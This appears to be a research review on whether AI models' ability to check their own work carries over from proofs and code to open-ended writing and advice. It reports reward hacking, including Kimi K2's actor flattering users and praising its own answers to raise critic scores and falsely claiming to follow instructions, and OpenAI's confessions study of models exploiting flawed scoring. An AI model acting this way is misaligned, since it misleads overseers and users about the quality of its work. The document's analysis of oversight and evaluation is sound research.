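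But in this stage another model serves as the answer key. If the verifier accepts a flawed proof, the writer receives a reward of 1.00 for approving it and at most 0.76 for correctly rejecting it. Training therefore rewards the model for predicting the verifier's verdict, which amounts to judging the proof correctly only when the verifier is right. Expert labels keep the verifier mostly accurate, so their quality matters throughout.

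Experts also take a long time to label proofs, especially harder ones. Shao and colleagues first used the verifier to suggest faults for the experts to review, then automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier judges several times whether the fault is real, and the analysis is confirmed if most of those judgments say it is. The proof gets the lowest score given by any analysis, provided enough of the analyses with that score are confirmed. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

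Repeated checking helps because a single check often misses a flaw. If each check has an independent 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, at least one of eight checks will find it 94% of the time, but a majority vote among them will usually miss it. Huang and colleagues got a similar result with real proofs. They rejected a proof as soon as any check found a flaw, and checked the surviving proofs in smaller and smaller pieces. GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate fell from about 34% to 18%, though the share of good proofs it accepted also fell, from 92% to 85%. Majority voting made almost no difference.

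Repeated checks can't reveal a kind of flaw that the verifier never detects. The automatic procedure would give a proof with only that kind of flaw a score of 1, and the next round of training would train the verifier to accept similar proofs. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't report how often the two agreed.

### How much the contest results show

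Some of the evidence for the finished DeepSeekMath-V2 comes from its own verifier, which scored the model's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition. For each of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the model wrote 32 proofs and revised each one up to seven times. The verifier scored the proofs that the model rated highest above the model's average proof. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can assess its own proofs accurately, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because training had rewarded the model for agreeing with the verifier.

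The contest results are stronger evidence because mathematical experts judged the proofs. The model solved 5 of the 6 problems at IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four problems and earned partial credit on a fifth. These scores came from a very large search. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

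The researchers report that every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and that the model typically identified the real faults in the proofs that fell short. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that a model can learn to check its own proofs. But the model fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in the three contests, so the evidence about its bad proofs comes from only four problems, far too few to estimate a false acceptance rate.

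The project shows that a model can get much better at producing valid proofs when it also learns to check them. It doesn't show that the checking skill came from final answers, because Shao and colleagues needed new expert labels for both the proofs and the analyses. Earlier training may still have reduced the number of labels they needed, since their verifier started from a model that had learned from worked reasoning in mathematics and code. Researchers could test whether training on final answers helps by giving the same expert labels to two copies of a model, only one of which had that training, and comparing how often each accepts its own invalid proofs.

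### Research mathematics without a solution sheet

Open research problems don't have official solutions for graders to consult, as contest problems do, so a model's check of its own proof matters more, and experts take longer to judge the proof. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that several purported solutions to the challenge's problems looked credible at first, but experts soon questioned them.

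A much larger test began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced new results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had set the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in the proof assistant Lean.

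OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). It withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated one argument and a construction in two papers that depended on it. All three lacked Lean proofs (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

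Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Either way, the error got through whatever checks the model and the company made before publication.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but the model's false acceptance rate can't be calculated from this because outsiders don't know how many bad proofs it wrote. On the roughly 3,600 problems missing from the release, the model may have reported failure or accepted a proof that some other check rejected. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called on OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The model's verdicts on those attempts would be even more useful for measuring self-verification.

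The instructions may also have affected how readily the model claimed success. According to thezvi, the prompt instructed the model to "resolve it and present a full solution" even if a problem was open, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2's prompt explicitly allows the model to report failure.

Outside review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found that seven were relevant and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The writing makes these errors harder to find. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow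 the paper on one of his favourite problems. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the release, it called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination", though that verdict could also be wrong.

Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal theorems matched the original problems, even for the results with a Lean proof. An earlier case shows that a formal proof can differ from the written work it accompanies. In September, OpenAI had published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a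 solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the formal check doesn't show whether the written proof is valid.

A valid proof can also come with an exaggerated description. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and described the result as part of another famous prize problem. After a group of physicists released the Lean code, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement explicitly excludes this type of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which OpenAI hadn't supplied. He adds in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that, in its assessments, the group mainly checked that the Lean code agreed with the written claims. Running Lean again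 couldn't settle his objection, because it isn't about the proof's logic.

Descriptions of a proof can also claim too little. In December, outside researchers reported that one of the published proofs, with a Lean formalization, settled a harder problem about circuit complexity than the one OpenAI had set, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*. Those who noticed included Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University. The proof was already public, but recognising what it had established required knowledge of the field.

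## Does self-checking carry over to open-ended work?

Trainers can't rely on expert agreement for short stories and career advice as they do for proofs. Developers would still like models to judge such work, because a model that ranked its own drafts well could learn from those rankings. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes the most explicit claim that skill at checking mathematics and code helps models judge open-ended work.

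### How Kimi K2 judges its own writing

K2 has about a trillion parameters. Its reinforcement learning included mathematics, logic puzzles and code, which come with reference answers or tests. It also included creative writing and open-ended questions, for which the model scored itself. The Kimi Team calls the model an actor when it writes and a critic when it judges. The two roles work together in a loop:

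1. Before reinforcement learning begins, the Kimi Team trains the critic on preference data, which marks some responses as better than others.
2. The actor writes several responses to an open-ended prompt.
3. The critic compares the responses in pairs, using a set of rubrics, and ranks them.
4. The ranking supplies the reward, so training makes the actor more likely to write responses like those the critic preferred.
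5. The actor also answers prompts that have an answer key. The Kimi Team uses these scored answers to keep updating the critic, which then returns to ranking open-ended responses.

The claim about transfer rests on the last step. According to the Kimi Team, this step grounds the critic's "more subjective judgments in verifiable data", so that progress on checkable tasks improves its judgment on tasks without an answer key.

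The Kimi Team doesn't explain exactly how scored answers are used to train the critic. A natural method would be to show the critic a right and a wrong answer to 3x + 7 = 22 and reward it for ranking the right one higher. After many such updates, the critic should be better at recognising correct algebra. If the updates strengthened a general habit, such as looking for the weakest claim, it might also be better at choosing between two pages of advice for the nurse who is thinking of leaving her ward for a law degree. Or it might only learn to re-solve equations, and still rank advice just as it learned to from the preference data.

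We can't tell from K2's results which of these happened. K2 won 85.0% of its comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, a test in which another language model picks the better answer, while the best of six rivals won 72.8%. In July 2025, a public leaderboard based on users' blind votes placed K2 fifth overall. Both results measure the quality of K2's answers, and K2 differs from its rivals in data, size and almost everything else about its training. The Kimi Team reports no comparison of K2 with a version trained without the critic updates, or of the critic's rankings with people's rankings of the same drafts. Even if the critic ranked stories very well, it could have learned to do so from the preference data it started with.

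### Critics trained on code

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to critique code, partly by having people insert bugs into programs for it to find. The researchers then ran it on ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. Most of these examples weren't code, and CriticGPT still found hundreds of errors in the collection.

This suggests that a critic trained on code can be useful on other text, but not that the code training made it useful there. GPT-4 could already find faults in prose, and a count of real errors doesn't include the good answers that the critic wrongly criticised. CriticGPT also judged output other than its own, so the evidence about self-verification is indirect. Its training signal didn't come only from programs, either. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists CriticGPT among critics that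 rely heavily on human-annotated critiques.

That paper's method replaces the annotators with program execution. A model first learns to write critiques from the results of running code. In the reinforcement learning stage, the critic comments on a program, another model revises the program in response, and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) tests the revision. This setup tests whether a critique is useful, which a correct verdict alone would not show. But it requires something to run, so it could not establish that the nurse's adviser had improved its page after a critique.

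OpenAI's later research on confessions is closer to self-verification. In 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a "confession", an account of whether the answer had complied with its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and never changes the reward for the answer, so hiding a shortcut shouldn't earn the model more reward. The researchers tested the model in situations outside its training, including ones that can lead a model to invent facts or exploit a flawed scoring system. Its confessions often disclosed its misbehaviour, and training made them modestly more honest.

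Honesty about known faults is useful, but checking also requires finding faults the model doesn't know about. A model that invented a citation may have some internal record of having done so. But the free-bus memo followed all of the council's instructions, so a completely honest confession could still leave out the mistake that ruins its forecast.

### Better answers without better verdicts

Several recent experiments ask whether training on mathematics improves open-ended answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most controlled of these. It trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts each with the same algorithm, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. It then tested the models on mathematics with MATH500 and on general requests with AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges each answer against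 one from a reference model and the score corrects for length.

| Training prompts | Source of the reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many fields | Answer key | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many fields | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
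| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics with an answer key raised the win rate by 25.6 percentage points, about 45% of the gain from training on chat with a reward model. More training questions with answer keys didn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many of these questions, from many fields, won only 30.3% of its comparisons.

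Part of the gain from training on mathematics may come from starting with a base model, which hasn't yet learned to behave like an assistant. Any training that gets it to read the request carefully and finish its answer could help a lot. But seeing what a conversation looks like isn't enough to produce the gain. When Yin and colleagues trained the same model to imitate 5,000 chat conversations, its win rate fell to 2.6%.

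None of these results, including the rise to 29.9%, shows that self-verification transferred, because Yin and colleagues didn't ask the models to judge their own answers. The model trained on mathematics might write better advice because it reasons more carefully on the first attempt, and still fail to catch its own mistakes. That would fit Kang and colleagues' finding that, in mathematics, imitating longer reasoning traces improved first answers much more than later corrections.

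The gap between 29.9% and 61.2% doesn't show that self-checking failed to transfer either. A model might learn to recognise weak advice without learning to write anything better, and its AlpacaEval score wouldn't reflect that. Yin and colleagues also used the answer key to reward only answers, not verdicts, so they were testing generation training. Verification training in mathematics could have a different effect on chat.

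The results are also uncertain because the judge, the language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct, may favor the same qualities as the reward model, which was trained on human preferences. Yin and colleagues partly addressed this by using a version of another test, Arena-Hard, that adjusts for length and formatting. The chat-trained model still won 77.0% of its comparisons, against 62.8% for the model trained on mathematics with an answer key. This makes it less likely that the chat-trained model learned only a popular layout from the reward model, but it doesn't establish that the advice was sound.

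Training on mathematics can make open-ended writing worse. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write and solve mathematics problems as part of a game. GPT-4o preferred its stories to the untrained model's in only 40.9% of comparisons. Its summaries won between 41.7% and 45.6% of comparisons across five sets of documents. By contrast, training on either stories or summaries improved the model's performance on the other.

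These results contradict the table less directly than they seem to. Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for success in the game rather than for matching an answer key, and they tested it on stories and summaries, while Yin and colleagues tested general requests. A habit of working in explicit steps might help a model answer a tax question but make its stories worse.

An average over many kinds of request can hide such losses. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge how 49 models responded in conversations about grief, loneliness and similar troubles. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for withholding advice when appropriate fell by 2.44 on a ten-point scale, while the average over all nine qualities judged fell by only 0.32. When the researchers told GPT-5 to listen rather than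 solve the problem, that score rose by 3.46 points, exceeding GPT-4.1's usual level.

GPT-5 could therefore hold back when told to, but it didn't by default. A self-check would catch this only if the model checked whether the person wanted advice at all, and a habit of looking for errors in the advice wouldn't lead it to do that. The scores call for caution because the judges agreed only weakly with people (a correlation of about 0.40), though people didn't agree much with one another on such conversations either.

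### The missing measurement

A direct test would measure how well a model's ranking of its own drafts agrees with rankings by people who don't know the model's choices, before and after verification training in mathematics or code. Nobody appears to have published such a test for essays, advice or research judgments, so the size of the effect is unknown, and it could be negative.

The nearest before-and-after comparison with human experts comes from a medical study. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with items such as whether the response recommends urgent care. HealthBench also includes physicians' verdicts on whether certain responses met certain items, so researchers can measure how well a model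 grades. The measure is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts.

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to write better responses, using a fixed copy of the model as the grader. The model's agreement with the physicians went from 0.670 before training to 0.675 after. This rise of 0.005 is hardly distinguishable from no change, because the untrained model's score varied between 0.6677 and 0.6707 when the researchers changed the randomness of its output. GPT-4.1, the best grader they tried, scored 0.709.

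This result suggests that a model can learn to write much better medical answers without becoming a worse grader. That is somewhat reassuring after the results in *To Mix or To Merge*, where a model trained on five subjects at once became much worse at judging its own reasoning. But the training used medical conversations with rubrics, so it doesn't test transfer from a domain with an answer key. The physicians' verdicts also came with the benchmark, so they can't be about the trained model's own responses.

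### When the model's own verdict is the reward

In a loop like K2's, the critic's mistakes do more damage than they would in a single check, because the actor learns from them. Suppose that a draft's score is

s = q + b

where q is its real quality and b is the judge's error. Assume that q and b are independent and vary equally, both following a bell curve. If the model writes 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 2.5 units above average, where a unit is the standard deviation of q. On average, only half of the excess is quality. A perfect judge would have gained about 1.8 units of quality, and this one gains about 1.25 while reporting 2.5.

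Training can make this worse than selection does, because selection is limited to the errors that occur among 16 drafts, while a model in training can gradually learn to produce text with a larger b than any of its early drafts had.

One likely source of error is a model's preference for its own style. Qwen3-32B gave its own responses to the hardest 1,000 HealthBench conversations a score of 0.288, while GPT-4.1 gave them only 0.147. Ye and colleagues also had the responses graded by Kimi K2, which hadn't written them, and it gave 0.250. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent inflation therefore shows up with an outside grader, and Ye and colleagues attribute it to the errors of weaker graders. The remaining 0.038 could reflect self-preference or simply Qwen3-32B's weaker grading. If Qwen3-32B had also graded another model's responses, the comparison could have separated the two.

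When a model ranks only its own drafts, self-preference can lead it to favour the ones most typical of its writing. Training then makes such drafts more common, so the next batch will probably be more alike, and a strange but better draft is less likely to appear. In tasks such as fiction, where many different outputs can be good, that could be a considerable loss even if each ranking seems reasonable.

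A written rubric may limit the effect of the critic's preferences, but the actor can learn to exploit the rubric. One of K2's rubrics forbids a response to begin by praising the user or the question, and another forbids any sentence that explains why the response is good. The Kimi Team introduced these rules to eliminate reward hacking, so the actor had presumably been using flattery and self-praise to raise its scores. For tasks with explicit instructions, the team added a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

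K2's rubrics also penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single decisive recommendation. The Kimi Team acknowledges that the model may therefore sound too certain about ambiguous questions. For example, a page advising the nurse to enrol could score higher than one saying that it's impossible to predict whether she would be happier as a lawyer. This is a particular problem for self-verification, because when a careful check shows that a question can't be settled, a statement of doubt is often the only useful thing it can add to the answer.

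Errors that the writer and the checker share, such as the bus memo's assumption about passengers, are the hardest to remove. As with proofs, repeated checks by the same model will probably keep missing them.

In Huang and colleagues' work on emotional support, the variation was about 0.095 when the same judge scored a conversation twice. Between judges from different model families it was 1.439, about 15 times as large. A model's verdict on its own reply could therefore be almost perfectly repeatable while most other judges disagree with it. Some of that disagreement may reflect taste rather than error, in which case there may be no correct verdict. Using judges from several families would reveal the disagreement, but not a mistake that all the families learned from similar training text.

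### Rubrics written by experts

Despite these risks, Ye and colleagues got good results when they let a model grade itself throughout training. Each conversation came with about 11 rubric items on average, and each item had a number of points, negative for harmful content. The model wrote four responses to a conversation, then judged separately whether each response met each item. The reward was

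S = (points for the items met) / (sum of the positive points available)

with any result below 0 raised to 0, and any result above 1 lowered to 1. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recommending urgent care and 3 for asking about other medicines, and takes off 4 for suggesting an unsafe dose. A response that recommends urgent care and also suggests the unsafe dose gets (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125.

After training on 4,000 of the easier conversations, Qwen3-32B scored as high as 0.500 on the 1,000 hardest ones. The untrained model scored 0.147, and the model trained with a fixed copy of itself as grader scored 0.446. GPT-4.1, which took no part in these training runs, graded all three, so the improvement wasn't just Qwen3-32B grading itself more leniently. Ye and colleagues list GPT-5 at 0.462.

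The model's agreement with physicians as a grader also did not decline during training, although nothing rewarded it for grading well. Ye and colleagues found that this agreement correlated with the length of the model's responses, and suggest a virtuous circle in which longer reasoning improves the model's grading, which then improves its responses. But the longer responses were less concise and harder to read, as one would expect when most of the points are for including something.

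The design deals with some of the problems of self-grading. Because each judgment concerns one specific item, a model's general bias toward its own style is less likely to affect it. The physicians have also already decided what matters in each conversation, so the model doesn't have to identify what to check. For the bus memo, a transport expert might have written an item such as "considers how the new passengers travel now", and a model might then easily detect that the memo fails it.

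The study provides little evidence about unaided checking because the physicians' rubrics contain much of the judgment that a self-checking model would need to supply. They also make this part of medicine much easier to check than ordinary advice. When Ye and colleagues trained on synthetic examples instead, performance still improved, but by less, which they attribute to the quality of the data. The final test used the same kind of rubric as the training, so both Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 might have credited a response that met the wording of a rubric item without helping the patient.

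### A writing game with a known answer

Wang and colleagues tried to get an answer key for open-ended work without any experts. Their method, SpyRL, is based on a party game in which one player, the spy, secretly has different information and the others try to identify them. In the version for summaries, five players receive a government report. Four players, the civilians, see the whole text, and the spy gets a copy with a continuous 20% blanked out. All five write a summary, read everyone's summaries, and vote on who the spy is.

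The program that runs the game chose the spy, so it can mark every vote as right or wrong. A correct vote earns 1 and an incorrect vote earns 0. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive:

Spy: −β(m − c)

Civilian: (β/4)(m − c) − λ(v − c)

Here m is the number of votes for the spy, c is the average number of votes per civilian, and v is the number of votes for the civilian in question. β and λ set the strength of the two terms. If both are 1 and the spy gets three votes while one civilian gets two, c is 0.5. The spy's reward is −2.5, the suspected civilian's is −0.875, and each of the other three civilians gets 1.125. The five rewards add up to zero, so one writer can gain only if others lose.

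Civilians therefore benefit from writing a summary that clearly draws on the whole report, and the spy benefits from hiding what it missed. Training alternates between writing and voting. When Wang and colleagues stopped updating the voters in the mathematics version of the game, accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at about 72%, compared with 79.5% for the full method. They suggest that the fixed voters could no longer tell the writers' improving outputs apart. Continuing to train the voters may therefore work better than using a fixed judge, though a judge that changes can also drift away from what people want.

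Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous stories that four versions of a 4-billion-parameter model wrote for 400 prompts from two collections. They ranked the SpyRL story above the untrained model's story for 80% of the prompts in one collection and 85% in the other. In a separate evaluation judged by GPT-4o, SpyRL won 59.3% and 56.2% of comparisons against training with rubric scores from Qwen3.5-27B. It won slightly less than half against training with rubric scores from GPT-4o itself.

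These results, too, are about answer quality. The evidence that the votes track quality comes from 100 story games and 100 summary games, in which GPT-4o tended to rank the outputs with more votes lower. Wang and colleagues use GPT-4o's rankings in place of human judgment, and they don't compare the voters before and after training. They also update the writing and voting parts of the system separately, so it isn't clear how much a better voter would improve the writer's assessment of its own work.

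The game's answer key also identifies only the player who had incomplete information, whereas a reader cares about the quality of the text. That player only sometimes writes the worst summary. If the blanked-out passage was an unnecessary appendix, the spy may write the best of the five summaries, and a voter who correctly recognises its quality will lose the point.

The approach could extend to some parts of advice. A program could remove the sentence about the nurse's two young children from one player's copy of her letter, and the voters would learn to suspect a page that ignores the children. This would train them to check advice against the facts the person supplied. It wouldn't help with a false belief that all five players share, such as thinking that law is a growing profession when it is shrinking.

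## How can transfer be tested where there is no answer key?

To test whether a model judges its own essays well, researchers need a standard to compare its verdicts with. If the standard reliably identifies good essays, it is an answer key, and the essays are checkable. Otherwise, researchers may count a correct verdict as wrong. So nobody can directly measure self-verification on work that is uncheckable in every respect.

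Uncheckable work lacks an answer key only at training time. A key may become available later, exist only for certain drafts, or cover only part of what makes a draft good. Researchers can score a model's verdicts against such a partial key, but they then have to assume that the model's other verdicts are about as reliable.

### Hiding a key, or waiting for one

The simplest method is to choose a domain that has an answer key and keep the key out of training. A team could train a model to check its algebra, never reward it for judging legal answers, and then compare its verdicts on law questions with an examiner's answers. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar test of a critic trained on code. The critic judged GPT-4o's responses in JudgeBench, a set of 350 items on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and was right 64.3% of the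 time, roughly matching stronger models. This is indirect evidence about self-verification because the critic was judging another model's responses. Estimating transfer would also require the same critic's score before training.

Tests that use questions with a known answer key, but hide the key from the model, tend to make transfer look easier than it is. A model can often check an exam answer by solving the problem again, which helps much less with an essay. The model may also have read the exam's answers during pretraining, even if nobody used them as rewards.

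Waiting for events avoids that leak. ForecastBench, a public test that began in 2024, includes only questions about events that haven't happened yet. To study self-verification, researchers could have a model write a forecast, judge its own reasoning, and wait for the outcome. But a sound forecast that gives an event an 80% chance still looks wrong one time in five, so one outcome is weak evidence of whether the model judged its reasoning correctly. Also, most questions, such as the nurse's choice of career, have no clear outcome within a few months.

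### Planting flaws in good work

Researchers can also create an answer key by inserting errors into good work and recording where they are. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* with 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. A language model made three altered copies of nearly every paper, each with four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one in the general content. The 357 errors had three levels of severity, ranging from a typo or a flipped sign to an abstract that contradicts the paper. The best system for each subject found 70.6% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81.1% of those in the machine learning papers.

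The systems also reviewed copies without planted flaws, and most had false-positive rates below 10% on them. This control is essential because a reviewer that flags every sentence will find every planted flaw. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers but didn't measure false positives. One version of GPT-5.5 found 66 of the errors and made 704 comments, while Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and made 227. We can't tell which reviewed better without knowing how many of their other comments were right.

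How many errors a model finds can depend as much on its instructions as on its skill. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the errors with a one-sentence prompt and 37.3% with a long, detailed one. GPT-5.5's rate hardly changed, from 60.5% to 61.3%. If training teaches a model what a long prompt would have told it, the model's improvement on a test with a short prompt could look like a new ability to find errors.

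The choice of flaws also matters. Litvak's first set was too easy to detect, so he began deleting text as well as altering it. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, such as a missing statement that the paper reported all its measures. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also found that missing premises were the hardest flaws for both human readers and models to detect. *FLAWS* (2025) aims its errors at a paper's central claims rather than choosing them from a standard list. The mistake in the bus memo is an unstated assumption beneath its central claim, so a test for that kind of mistake needs both omissions and errors aimed at central claims.

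A grader may also give a flaw too little weight. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers planted seven errors, each in a separate copy of one project. The graders gave the original an average of 95%. Only fabricated data lowered the mark substantially, even though another error was claiming to estimate a cause while measuring only an association.

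Planted flaws may differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the CriticGPT study, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that bugs inserted by paid programmers were, on average, more severe and harder for people to spot than bugs people had already caught in ChatGPT's code. They also trained classifiers to check whether the editing had left obvious traces. Small classifiers struggled to tell altered code from unaltered code, which is some reassurance that it had not. Even so, a model that finds errors planted by someone else may miss errors that follow from its own beliefs.

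### Asking experts who don't know the source

Experts can judge natural drafts, as long as they don't know which model wrote a draft or what verdict the model gave it. They should also work separately, so that their disagreement shows how reliable their labels are.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested replies to simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. On 75 conversations, three clinicians separately judged whether a reply met each of several written criteria. Their agreement was 0.640 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But when clinicians labelled individual turns of the conversations, their agreement on a similar scale was only about 0.03, and Rein and colleagues withdrew the analysis that depended on those labels. Clinicians' judgments may therefore be usable as an answer key for some questions but not others,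 so a transfer test should measure agreement on each question separately.

Rein and colleagues also tested models on their own failures. They showed a model its own reply that had missed a criterion alongside one that met it, and asked which was better without saying which was its own. In another version, they told the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. For only 4.1% of the lost points, the model couldn't apply the criterion even when told it. For 85.0%, the model could pick out the reply that met the criterion but didn't consider it the better reply.

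A model that disagrees with an expert panel may therefore be unable to detect a fault, or may detect it but not count it as a fault. Training in mathematics might improve detection without changing what the model counts as a fault. A test in which the model only judges whether a draft is good would not distinguish these two causes of disagreement. Rein and colleagues also leave open whether the clinicians or the models have the better standards, and a panel vote can't settle that.

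### Checking answers against each other

Two answers can contradict each other even if nobody knows which is right. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used this to test models on questions without known answers. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and a model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his record. Researchers could test self-verification this way by rewording an essay without changing its argument and seeing whether the model's verdict changes. If it does, at least one verdict is wrong, but a checker that approves every essay would always pass this test.

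Agreement between different judges has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues, studying emotional support, use agreement among judges from different model families as evidence of reliability because human ratings were too unstable. When they rewrote a rubric around specific things judges could count, disagreement between strong judges fell by 85%. The new rubric may have defined quality more clearly or replaced it with something easier to count.

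A more demanding method requires critics to prove an answer wrong. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) accept an answer unless a critic produces a specific error that someone can check, such as a counterexample. A panel of models judges only the alleged error, and people decide if the panel isn't unanimous, so nobody has to understand the whole answer. They tested the method on mathematics with eight models.

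If a critic proves an error in an essay that its author had approved, the author's verdict was wrong, so the number of such cases is a minimum for the number of false acceptances. Marro and colleagues stress that an answer that survives scrutiny isn't necessarily correct. Their method also works only on mistakes that leave checkable evidence. It would catch a wrong total in the bus memo but perhaps not a wrong forecast, since a critic could show that some passengers used to walk but not how many.

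### Supervision by non-experts

*Sandwiching* tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Non-experts supervise the model with some form of help, and experts, who know more than the model, take no part until they grade the result at the end. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), non-experts labelled answers to two sets of hard questions by talking with a model, and did surprisingly well, though imperfectly. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software planning and measures the gap between what a model achieves under non-expert and expert supervision.

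Non-experts could use the model's verdicts on its own work to help them judge it. If non-experts accept 60 of 100 unsound legal memos and experts accept 20, the gap is 40 memos. Showing the non-experts a trained model's self-checks might reduce their acceptances to 50, closing a quarter of the gap. Repeating the test with self-checks from a model without the self-verification training would show how much of the improvement came from that training. Testing the readers on sound memos too would show whether they had just become more suspicious of every memo.

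Non-experts can match the experts' verdicts without checking anything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a weak AI judge sometimes repeated a debater's claim as if it were verification, even when its verdict was right. People may do the same with a confident self-check. This method also uses the experts' grades as its answer key, so it can't test work that experts misjudge.

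### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

An early method for open-ended text asks separately whether a model can write well, recognise a flaw, and explain it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to do all three, mainly with short summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. To put the abilities on a single scale, they measured how much each helped to choose between two summaries by the same model:

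- **Generating:** take a summary at random.
- **Discriminating:** take the summary that the model thinks is less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critiquing:** have the model criticise both, let people judge whether the criticisms are valid and serious, and take the summary with the less serious fault.

People then compare the chosen summaries with the model's usual output. A random choice scores 50%, and a perfect choice between two scores at most 75%. If discriminating scores 62% and critiquing 57%, the model can judge its own summaries to some extent, and may detect flaws that its critiques don't mention.

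Discriminating worked better than generating whenever the models could do the task at all. It also worked better than critiquing on satisfiability puzzles and on summaries, where the gap didn't shrink in larger models. But critiquing worked better than discriminating on addition and reading comprehension, so the relation between noticing a flaw and explaining it seems to depend on the task.

Because both summaries answer the same question, a model can't score well just by recognising which questions are hard. But choosing the better summary doesn't show that either is acceptable. The comparison also slightly favours critiquing, since people throw out the invalid criticisms. Discriminating has a different advantage, because a model might recognise a writer's style and guess how good that writer usually is.

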